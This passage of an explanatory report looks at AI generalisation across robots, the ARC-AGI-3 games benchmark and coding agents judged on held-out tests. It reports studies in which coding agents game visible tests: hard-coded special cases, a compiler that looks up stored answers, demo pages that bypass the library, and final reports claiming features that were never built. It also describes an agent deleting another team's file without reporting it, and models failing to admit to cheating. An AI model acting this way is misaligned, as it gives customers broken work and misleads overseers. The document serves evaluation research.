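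That is true for someone who only wants to use an air fryer, but not for someone who wants to know what the robot will do with the next appliance. If the robot needs a close match in its training data, it will work with popular appliances and fail with thousands of less common ones, and the developer will have to add examples one at a time, as Digital did with R1's rules. If it can combine opening, placing and closing in new ways, it should work with many appliances that aren't in its training data.

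Retraining the model could distinguish between the two explanations. The company would train one version after removing every recording of an air fryer, including those from DROID, and another after removing the same number of unrelated recordings instead. If only the first version lost the skill, it depended on the air fryer recordings.

In a broader experiment of this kind, Ai and colleagues removed the fifth of their data with the greatest variety of tasks. Performance on short new tasks fell substantially, and much more than when they removed a random fifth. This shows that variety helps, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because the most varied fifth probably also contained many close matches.

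Retraining also depends on finding all the close matches, and some may be missed because a recording has a misleading label or shows the relevant movement only in passing. A more convincing test would use purpose-built appliances with mechanisms that no product has. For example, a drawer might open only after a quarter turn of its handle. No recording could contain such an appliance, so success with several of them would be good evidence that the model recombines skills.

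### Tests across laboratories

Nearly all the results so far come from the company that built the models, and outsiders have trouble checking them. *AutoEval* (2025) notes that policies are sensitive to lighting, camera angle and the type of robot, so a test is hard to reproduce elsewhere even with the same objects and hardware. It uses one learned program to judge whether the robot succeeded and another to put the objects back, so the tests need much less human labour.

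*RoboArena* (2025) describes another approach, in which a network of evaluators in different places compares policies in pairs. Each comparison takes place under one evaluator's conditions, so the tests don't have to be identical everywhere. A developer also can't easily tune a policy for so many rooms. But pairwise comparisons mainly rank policies, and a buyer needs to know how often the best one fails.

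A model can score far lower on a public benchmark than in its developer's own tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* lists 20.5% for the original π0.5 on the MolmoSpaces benchmark, and 30.8% for a smaller version made by Multiverse Computing. Multiverse reported both figures and had an interest in the comparison. MolmoSpaces also uses different tasks from Physical Intelligence's tests, so the lower score doesn't contradict the 83%, but a customer's chores will differ from those tests too.

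### Robots on sale in late 2026

The largest test in unfamiliar homes so far comes from Figure, a Californian humanoid robot company. In September 2026 its founder, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and tested its robots there without new training. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the robots completed 56% of trials, which involved tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Robots trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%.

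Figure counted only fully completed tasks, so its 56% success rate is a stricter measure than a score with partial credit. The result is good evidence of generalisation across homes, at least in one part of California. It is poor evidence of reliability, because a robot with that success rate would complete three chores in a row about 18% of the time if its failures were independent.

Customers can already order NEO, a humanoid robot from 1X. Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) gives the price as $20,000, or $499 a month, with the first deliveries to US homes due in late 2026. The robot will not be fully autonomous at first, and remote operators will steer it, which raises questions about privacy. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) also reported in October that an operator in a virtual-reality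 headset controls NEO.

An operator who steers a robot throughout a chore can serve only one home at a time, whereas a Waymo worker can help many cars because each needs help only occasionally. If operators cost $20 an hour, the monthly fee would pay for 25 hours of their time, with nothing left for the robot. The fee is therefore viable only if customers use the robot sparingly or it soon does most of the work without an operator.

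Physical Intelligence offers its models to other companies rather than to households. Its partners use them to fold laundry and pack orders (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Physical Intelligence*, 2026). The company has opened a trial service in which developers upload their own data, train the model further on it and run the result on their robots (Physical Intelligence, *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). General training reduces the data each developer needs, but the service still relies on data from each application. Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026) reported in October that the company had no revenue yet but was in talks at a valuation of about $20 billion.

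Robot vacuum cleaners have worked in unfamiliar homes for more than 20 years. Black and colleagues cite the Roomba as an example of a robot that generalises to new homes because its task consists of a few simple actions. A vacuum cleaner has to get around a room, but it doesn't need to recognise most of the objects there, and its owner can clear small items such as socks off the floor first.

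## Learning unfamiliar games without instructions

Waymo's city launches and the household robot trials provide little evidence about adaptability, because nobody published how much experience the systems needed in each new place. Games are easier to study because a computer can count every move and a designer can invent a game that no player has seen. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 such games released in March 2026, compares AI models with people. The best AI score rose from 0.5% in March to 100% by November, but the model that reached 100% scored 70.3% when run with different software around it.

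### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet's 2019 paper on generalisation also proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can increase a system's skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. Suppose two people who know equally little about chess reach the same standard, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000. By this definition, the first is more intelligent, at least at chess.

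In simplified form, each task that a system learns adds to its score in proportion to

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the score is an average over many tasks. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, experience is the relevant information it received while learning, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what it learned from. For the noughts-and-crosses program mentioned earlier, the generalisation difficulty is zero, so its score is zero too.

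Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs. Nobody can calculate those lengths in general, so a practical test has to approximate the formula by using tasks that are new to everyone, need only knowledge that everyone has, and let the tester count or limit experience.

### From grid puzzles to games

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consisted of puzzles with coloured grids. The test taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format, but people need about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30.

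Developers found ways to do well on these puzzles without much adaptation, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and an annual competition. In 2020 the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of operations that its author had written by hand. More recently, developers could have a model invent puzzles like the public ones, solve them, check the answers and train on the correct solutions. After millions of rounds, most hidden puzzles would resemble one the model had practised on.

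The foundation believes something like this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When it gave grids of numbers to Google's Gemini 3 without naming the test, the model's reasoning described 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use those colours, but the prompt did not mention them.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns. Nobody explains the controls, the objects or how to win, so the player has to learn these by acting and watching what changes. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

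The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would be of little help. They also tested whether one program could solve two games with less than half the code of two separate programs, which would mean the games were probably too similar.

The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 hidden. It uses 55 of the hidden games to test commercial models, which run on their developers' servers, so there is a small risk that these games leak. The other 55 are for the competition, whose entries run without internet access. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics.

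A score on the public games proves very little. The foundation itself released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human players' moves. This is the same kind of special-casing as in a leap-year program that just checks a list of three years.

### How the scoring works

The score for a level depends on how many actions the model took (a) compared with a human baseline (h):

(h/a)²

If people need 10 actions to complete a level and the model takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. If it takes 20, it scores 25%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time before each one. To save money, official tests stop a model at five times the human baseline. The model in the first example would be cut off after 50 actions, and any level it completed would earn at least 4%.

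Later levels count more toward the score. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that completes the first three levels at human speed gets 40%, while one that completes only the first level, the tutorial, gets at most 6.7%.

*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize changed the baseline and the cap in April. At launch, h was the number of actions the second-best human tester took on that level, and no level could score more than 100%. Now h is the median number of actions among testers who completed the level, and the cap is 115%. The old baseline sometimes rewarded luck, because in at least one level an early blind choice could rule out the shortest solution. Under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still finish below 100%.

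The published formula is now min(1.15, h/a)². Taken literally, it would let a level score up to 132%, but the accompanying text gives a maximum of 115%. The discrepancy has little effect, since no game can score more than 100% overall. ARC Prize estimated that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point, so they don't explain the much larger rise that followed.

Under the new rule, a model can score 100% without matching people on every level. If it takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the first of five levels, it scores 25% there. If it scores 115% on each of the other four, its weighted average is 109%, which the scoring caps at 100%.

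The human baseline also leaves out everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two testers completed each game, usually out of about ten who tried it. On the public games, testers succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so a model that scores 100% on harder ones is far better at them than a typical person.

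### Scores from March to December 2026

At the March launch, no leading model reached 1%. The table shows some later results on the hidden games. The standard harness is the same simple software for every model, while a provider adapter uses memory features that the developer designed for its model.

| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
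| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The higher November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which doesn't label the harness. The figure for Fable 5.2 is so far above its standard score that it almost certainly came from an adapter. The earliest scores aren't strictly comparable with later ones either. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize had rewritten the standard prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, and would not retest the six earlier models because of the cost.

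OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave the 99.9% figure, and many reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two models were run in different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in two months.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter and the most reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected even a model that could finish the games to explore much more than people do. Once the best models have worked out how a game behaves, they play about as efficiently as a person. Astra kept its notes in a compact shorthand of its own, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

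Astra used actions efficiently but was expensive to run. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished. At the 42% completion rate on the public games, that is about $35 per finished game, though the figure would be higher for the hidden games because they are harder.

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. Entrants had to use models that run offline on limited hardware, so this score isn't directly comparable with those of the commercial models. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize, which ARC Prize offers to the first eligible agent to score 100% (*ARC-AGI-3 Competition*).

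### Whether a model should keep its reasoning

A reasoning model writes out private working before it answers. In the July version of the standard harness, the model lost this working after every move. It still had access to its earlier moves and the short notes it had attached to them, but once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on each turn. OpenAI's researchers changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that it trains its models to work this way and uses the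 same settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so a test without them measures a setup its customers would never use.

ARC Prize designed the standard harness to be the same for every company. It believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. It also wanted to exclude software that people had prepared for the test, because a result obtained with such software would partly measure their preparation.

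Chollet narrowed the disagreement in his reply to OpenAI, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings "that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that any customer can use. He acknowledged that allowing these settings makes comparisons between companies less equal, but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs are published. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score.

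OpenAI has the better case on whether the settings are fair. Retained reasoning isn't special-casing, because it contains no information about the games and is useful in any long task. It also makes the comparison with people more equal, since human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. But the standard harness also measures a useful skill, because an agent that hands its work to a colleague or another program depends on what it chose to write down.

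The adapter mattered more than how much the model reasoned. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The adapter raised the score by more than 60 percentage points even with the reasoning setting at "none", when there should be little private reasoning to keep. Much of that gain presumably came from how the adapter manages the game's history. ARC Prize did not test the two features separately, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

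Adaptability scores therefore depend on both the model and the harness, so buyers need the score for the harness they will use. This also applies outside games, for instance to agents that try to reproduce scientific results.

### Hand-built harnesses on new games

Before the launch, the foundation worked with outside teams that built harnesses for three of the public games. A team at Duke University let the model write Python code to search the record of its own moves. The company Symbolica used one model to direct several others, which explored the game and sent back short summaries. Both harnesses solved all three games.

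The foundation then ran harnesses built this way on public games that their builders had not seen. The Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but the model scored 0% on another game, BP35, with or without the harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that success on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

That conclusion is too strong for these two results. Both games were new to the builders, yet the harness helped on TR87 and not on BP35. BP35 was also harder for people, with 2 of 14 testers finishing it, compared with 6 of 12 for TR87. The idea behind the harness was also fairly general, since searching a record of past actions is useful in many tasks. Alexis Fox, one of the harness's creators, later won first place with co-authors in the 2026 competition's paper track, using an approach of this kind.

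Competition entries are better evidence that knowledge of the public games can mislead a developer. ARC Prize gave prizes for the best entries up to the end of June. The third-placed developer reported that tests on the public games did not reliably predict the score on hidden ones. Tufa Labs, which came first, found that its agent's handmade tools lowered performance, and that the model did better when it improvised its own.

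An agent can also learn a game without any change to its model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that tests its guesses with short runs of moves. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files, which it can consult when the earlier conversation is no longer available. Running a compressed open model on a single graphics card, it scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Teams can see that leaderboard during the contest and adjust their entries to it, and the figure isn't comparable with Tufa Labs' winning score.

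Nobody trained Frieder's agent on the test games, but it was built to play games of this kind. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to keep such agents off its official leaderboard. By the definitions used here, the agent generalises, because it handles games that its developer never saw. This doesn't show how it would do on a task without grids, levels and a short list of controls.

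### What fixed games leave untested

GPT-6 Astra's result is strong evidence of adaptability, because it learned dozens of unfamiliar games from less experience of each than people needed. However, the action count covers only experience within the game, whereas Chollet's formula also includes what a system knew beforehand. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would also need few actions, so its score would look the same. The hidden games make such practice less effective, but they share their grid, controls and structure with the public ones. Testing the same models on new games with a different interface would help separate learning ability from practice.

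Astra's results on other work were mixed. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Astra the same overall score as the model it replaced. Astra did better on long office tasks, but worse on a benchmark weighted by economic value and on customer support for a bank. A buyer who chose Astra for its ARC-AGI-3 score could have got a system that was worse than its predecessor at the job they needed done.

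The games are also simpler than most work in ways that make learning faster. ARC Prize notes that they are deterministic, meaning that the same move in the same position always has the same effect, and closed-ended, meaning that every game has a fixed goal. A player can therefore learn what a control does in a given position from one observation. If a control worked only 90% of the time, the chance of an unbroken run of successes would not fall below 5% until the 29th try. Efficiency in a deterministic game does not show how well an agent copes with customers who change their minds or a website that sometimes fails to load.

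Players also get clear feedback, because a new level appears when they succeed, and most mistakes set them back only a few moves. An agent that pays the wrong supplier may get no feedback for a month. To measure adaptation in its own work, a company would have to replace the move count with another measure, such as the number of corrections its staff make before the agent gets a new type of task right.

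In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but considered the robustness of its new ability the key unanswered question. He expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC-AGI-3's designers could extend the benchmark to test part of this by changing one rule halfway through a game without warning and counting how many actions a model takes to notice and recover. A model that learned the old rule in five moves might keep applying it for fifty moves after the change.

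## Coding agents that satisfy the visible tests

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows a new level when the player succeeds, but software has no such signal, so programmers write tests. A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares its output with the right answer. A coding agent can run these tests and revise its code until they all pass. It may also write code much faster than anyone will read it, so its customer has little besides the test results to judge it by. But an agent can pass a test by special-casing it, just as the list of three leap years passed a test on ten years. Unlike Digital's engineers, who knew what each special rule in R1 was for, the customer may not know that the program contains special cases.

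### Agents built to a written requirement

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such work carries over to new cases. Its benchmark, published in October, has 25 tasks in which a coding agent, called the builder, must create or improve another agent. The finished agent must then do one recurring job by itself, such as translating scientific papers or answering questions about a company's database. In ten creation tasks, the builder starts with an empty folder; in ten editing tasks, it adds features to an existing product; and in five optimisation tasks, it tries to raise a working agent's score on an established benchmark.

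For each creation or editing task, the builder gets a written requirement and two example cases. It can submit its work several times (up to ten in eight hours for a creation task) and receives scores and comments, but only on those two cases. The researchers then freeze the delivery and run it on six held-out cases, which have new inputs and cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out. In one of the translation task's example cases, the agent must translate a four-page note with a scanned page into Chinese. In one held-out case, it must translate into Japanese a two-column paper with a paragraph that continues onto the next page.

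The researchers call the quality of a delivered agent its fidelity, F:

F = V × E[μ(x, y)]

V is 1 if the agent meets basic conditions, such as launching and producing readable output, and 0 otherwise. μ(x, y) measures, from 0 to 1, how well result y satisfies the requirement on case x. E is the average over all the cases the requirement covers and over repeated runs of each. Nobody can run every case, so the researchers estimate F from the held-out cases and report it on a scale from 0 to 100.

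The gap between demonstrated and delivered performance is the average score on the development cases minus the average score on the held-out ones. Suppose an agent scores 90 on both development cases, then 60, 30, 0, 0, 0 and 0 on the held-out cases. Its held-out average is 15, so the gap is 75 points.

| Builder | Creation, held-out score | Editing, held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.1 | 31.6 |
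| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

Success on the examples said little about the rest. Eleven creation runs ended development with a score of 90 or more, and they averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. Many of the created agents didn't work at all: 58% of their held-out runs crashed, timed out or failed another basic condition. Reading the code would not have revealed this. When an AI judge graded the source code without running it, the deliveries that later scored zero got an average of 44.2, and the others got 45.8. (These averages leave out Qwen3.6, which did worst on both measures.)

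The optimisation tasks give clearer evidence of special-casing, because their development and held-out cases came from the same pool. On average, the builders' chosen versions beat the starting agent by 13.1 points on the development cases and by 1.8 on the held-out ones. Luck explains part of the difference, since the evaluation kept whichever version had scored best in development. But in 14 of the 25 runs, the researchers found that the builder had fitted the agent to the visible cases. On PinchBench, a set of office and research tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote instructions for the visible types of task and used keywords to choose between them. The agent's score rose by 59.4 points in development but fell by 15.1 on the held-out tasks, where it did worse than the starting agent on 20 and better on six.

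### A program written for two examples

The clearest case of special-casing came from Qwen3.6, a small open model, in the database task. It wrote a single 2,073-line program that never called an AI model. The program searched each request for phrases from the two examples. It treated a request containing "recognized net sales" or "decline by market" as the first example, a sales report, and one containing "adoption" or "active_organization" as the second. It then ran database queries written for that example, with the quarter's dates and the refund cut-off hard-coded.

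Over ten rounds, the program's development score rose from 38 to 99 and ended at 96. According to the comments in the last round, its dashboard switched between two fixed panels instead of choosing what to show based on the data. The judge still gave that example 92 out of 100.

The held-out requests were for other analyses of other databases. On five of them, the program stopped after a hundredth of a second with the message "Unknown case type: None". The sixth request evidently contained one of the phrases, because the program ran a query, but the query failed with the error "no such table: organizations". All six runs scored zero.

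A customer who only wanted those two reports might be happy with this program at first, since it is fast and has no AI model to pay for. But the dates are fixed, so it would be wrong as soon as the customer needed the next quarter's figures.

The error messages, like MYCIN's "unrecognized response", at least showed that the program had failed. Other failures were easier to miss. One builder added a feature to OpenWiki, an agent that documents software. The result met every basic condition and reported that its work was complete, but four of the five kinds of output it was supposed to produce were empty in every held-out case.

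The builders' reports were more reliable when they admitted problems. Wang and colleagues compared the final reports from the creation and optimisation tasks with records of what the builders had done. The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

### More examples and an instruction to test

An obvious remedy is to give the builder more examples. The researchers tried this on two creation tasks, translating papers and turning documents into slides. They had the builder, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, build each agent three times and scored every build on the same four held-out cases.

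| Task | No examples | Two examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating papers | 0.0 | 34.3 | 33.2 |
| Making slides | 4.2 | 33.5 | 15.2 |

The first two examples helped a lot, and the next two brought no further gain. This is only weak evidence that extra examples are useless, because agents built under the same conditions varied so much. The three translation agents built with four examples had a standard deviation of 28.8 points.

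In another experiment, the researchers told the builder to write at least six varied test cases of its own, run its agent on them and fix what went wrong. The average across all six held-out cases rose from 39.2 to 48.9 for translation and from 29.6 to 31.2 for slides. Both changes are small compared with the variation between builds. The slide agents were more consistent, but three builds are too few to establish that the improvement is real. A builder that has misunderstood the requirement also can't correct itself this way, because its tests will contain the same misunderstanding.

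Allowing more time didn't close the gap either. The researchers rebuilt all ten creation tasks and let the finished agents spend 25 minutes on each case instead of ten. The agents' last development scores averaged 70.3, but their scores on held-out cases averaged 31.5. The theorem-proving agent fell from 100 to 16.7. However, an agent that answered questions about documents fell only from 98.8 to 81.2, so good performance on the development cases sometimes carries over to held-out ones.

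### Whether higher scores were possible

These results are for models from the first three quarters of 2026. The main comparison included no Claude model and nothing as recent as GPT-6 Astra, which did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Newer models would probably do better on AgentSWE too, but nobody has published their scores.

The scores also depend on a model that the builder didn't choose. Every created agent had to use GPT-5.6 Sol for its own reasoning, and every edited agent DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. This makes the comparison between builders fair, but a customer who gave the agent a stronger model might get better results from the same code.

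AI judges graded the results, and GPT-5.6 Sol graded agents it had built itself. It showed no obvious favouritism, since it came third. Judging also had no effect on the 58% of runs that failed the automatic checks. The runs that were judged averaged about 27, so even the agents that worked usually met only a small part of the requirement.

A more serious problem is that AgentSWE has no reference solutions to show that high scores are attainable. The creation tasks are based on mature open-source programs, but the researchers added capabilities and don't report scores for the original programs. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the requirements, cases and grading rules, which the researchers then checked and revised. If some held-out cases are practically impossible to pass, the gap exaggerates how much the builders special-cased.

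Some of the tasks are clearly feasible. GPT-5.6 Sol built a new feature for a tutoring program three times; one build scored 90.5 and the other two scored about 33. No builder scored above 11.7 when asked to build an agent that extracts data from web pages. Without a reference solution, nobody can tell whether that task is impossible or just too hard for these builders.

### Tasks with a reference solution

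Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, avoided this problem. They set 30 programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format to the core of an operating system, and supplied a reference program for each that passes every test. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the held-out tests combine them. In the database task, for example, visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test may require all three in one query. The researchers' measure is

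Δ = s(visible) − s(held-out)

where s is the share of tests passed. A correct program has a gap of zero, but so does one that fails everything, so the gap is informative only alongside the scores.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but with Claude Opus 4.6 the pass rate on held-out tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower, depending on how the surrounding software searched for improvements. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. It handled each feature in separate code, so the grouping code couldn't find columns that the joining code had brought in.

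Another agent had to write a compiler to turn C programs into instructions a computer can run. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search software kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. A customer choosing between the two by those tests would have made the same mistake.

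Deliberate tricks like this were rare, and most gaps came from features that didn't work together. The worst gaps grew with program size. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, although size only weakly predicted the gap in any single run.

Zhao and colleagues also tried adding visible tests that combined features. The gap in the database task shrank from 35 points to 9, but the gap in the compiler task grew by 25 points. Extra tests can show an agent what it has overlooked, but they help less when it can't get the parts to work together.

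Scores on visible and held-out tests can also differ when nobody has cheated. The researchers tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all of the difference came from the compiler accepting invalid programs that it should have rejected. Its developers had checked it against more than 900 programs, all of them valid.

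### A library that did no work

Held-out cases reveal programs that fail on new inputs, but a program can pass them and still not be what the customer ordered. In *Building to the Test*, a Microsoft study from June, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to recreate, for the web framework Angular, a table component that Microsoft uses in products such as Teams. The original works with React, another framework for building web pages, and lets users sort and select rows and resize columns. The Angular version had to be a library, meaning code that other programmers can reuse in their own applications.

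The researchers wrote 222 tests that operate the table in a web browser, and the React original passes all of them. The tests have to run on a demonstration page that uses the library, because a library displays nothing by itself. The agents never saw the test code.

The study used GitHub's Copilot coding agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model did the task three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 18 runs. In the first condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them and see which failed, but its instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, it had the same access without that instruction.

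| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7: tests passed | Claude runs where the library did its job | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT-5.5 runs where the library did its job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to tests | 177, 165, 189 | 3 of 3 | 148, 166, 173 | 3 of 3 |
| Access, with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 3 of 3 | 221, 222, 161 | 1 of 3 |
| Access, no warning | 222, 222, 222 | 1 of 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 0 of 3 |

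Without the tests, the agents wrote genuine but incomplete libraries. Agents that had the tests scored almost perfectly, but in seven of the 12 runs the demonstration page did some of the library's work. For example, the page had its own sorting code, while the library's was unused or missing.

To confirm this, the researchers replaced parts of the library with code that did nothing and reran the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed, so they didn't depend on the library's resizing code. In a Claude run, where the page did depend on the library, the same change cut the number of passes from 29 to 17. The researchers also disabled the 12 library functions they had identified as unused, one at a time, and the results never changed. The tests never ran those functions, so it is unknown whether they work.

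GPT-5.5 bypassed its library in every run in which it used the tests, with or without the warning. The only GPT-5.5 run in the table that didn't bypass its library never ran the tests, and it scored 161. Another GPT-5.5 run delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library, yet its final message listed sorting, selection and resizing among the finished parts. Claude built a working library in all three runs with the warning, but in only one of the three without it. The instructions also differed in other ways, so the warning may not explain the difference.

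Even when Claude's library worked, its behaviour depended on whether it had access to the tests. Without access, it wrote 10 or 11 files of its own tests in each run and prepared the library for publication, but it did neither when it had access.

The study covers one task and two models, with three runs per condition, so it shows that this failure happens but not how common it is. It also doesn't show that customers should withhold tests. Claude's three runs with tests and a warning all got a perfect score and produced a working library, and none of the runs without tests did nearly as well.

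### Overfitting, reward hacking and building to the test

Separating these failures into three patterns is more useful than calling them all "reward hacking", because each pattern needs a different check. Researchers often use the single term for all of them, and SpecBench applies it to the whole gap.

| Pattern | What happens | Example | Check that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | The program fits the visible cases and fails on others | The database program with phrases from two examples | Run held-out cases |
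| Reward hacking | The agent exploits a flaw in the scoring or breaks a rule instead of doing the task | Changing the program that calculates the score | Examine what the agent did |
| Building to the test | The tested behaviour is real, but the product the customer ordered doesn't supply it | The unused sorting code | Disable the product and rerun the tests |

A system can overfit without trickery, as the sepsis alarm did through shortcut learning. The patterns can also overlap. The compiler that looked up its answers was overfitted, and its author had exploited the visible tests being a fixed list. In Ma and colleagues' study, by contrast, the tests were sound and a correct library would have passed them all. More held-out cases might not have helped, because a page that sorts the test data properly can probably sort other data too.

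Special-casing can also occur in the model itself, rather than in the code it writes. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from public software projects, which models may have seen during training. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised these projects by renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewording the problem descriptions, without changing what the software did. The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same disguise didn't lower scores on problems newer than the models, so the drop wasn't just a result of harder work. Part of the original scores had come from familiarity with the projects. Performance on a company's private code is likely to be closer to the lower scores.

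### How often current models cheat

Rates of deliberate cheating vary widely between current models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the benchmark's figure for Gemini 4 Neon with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

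| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google made both the Gemini models, so the developer's name is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than special-casing. It includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

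An agent that rarely cheats can still write programs that fail on new cases. Most of the gaps in SpecBench came from agents that had tried to write a real program and failed. A customer choosing a coding agent therefore needs its held-out test results as well as its cheating rate.

The rate also depends on the kind of task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five models cybersecurity exercises with explicit rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that each model cheated in 7.8 to 14.1% of its 475 runs, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. AISI tested older models on different tasks, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Gray Swan's.

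Asking an agent whether it cheated is an unreliable check. AISI found that the models didn't consistently admit to cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. When they acknowledged the action, they often said the rules allowed it, and some may have misunderstood the rules.

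## Running the same agent many times

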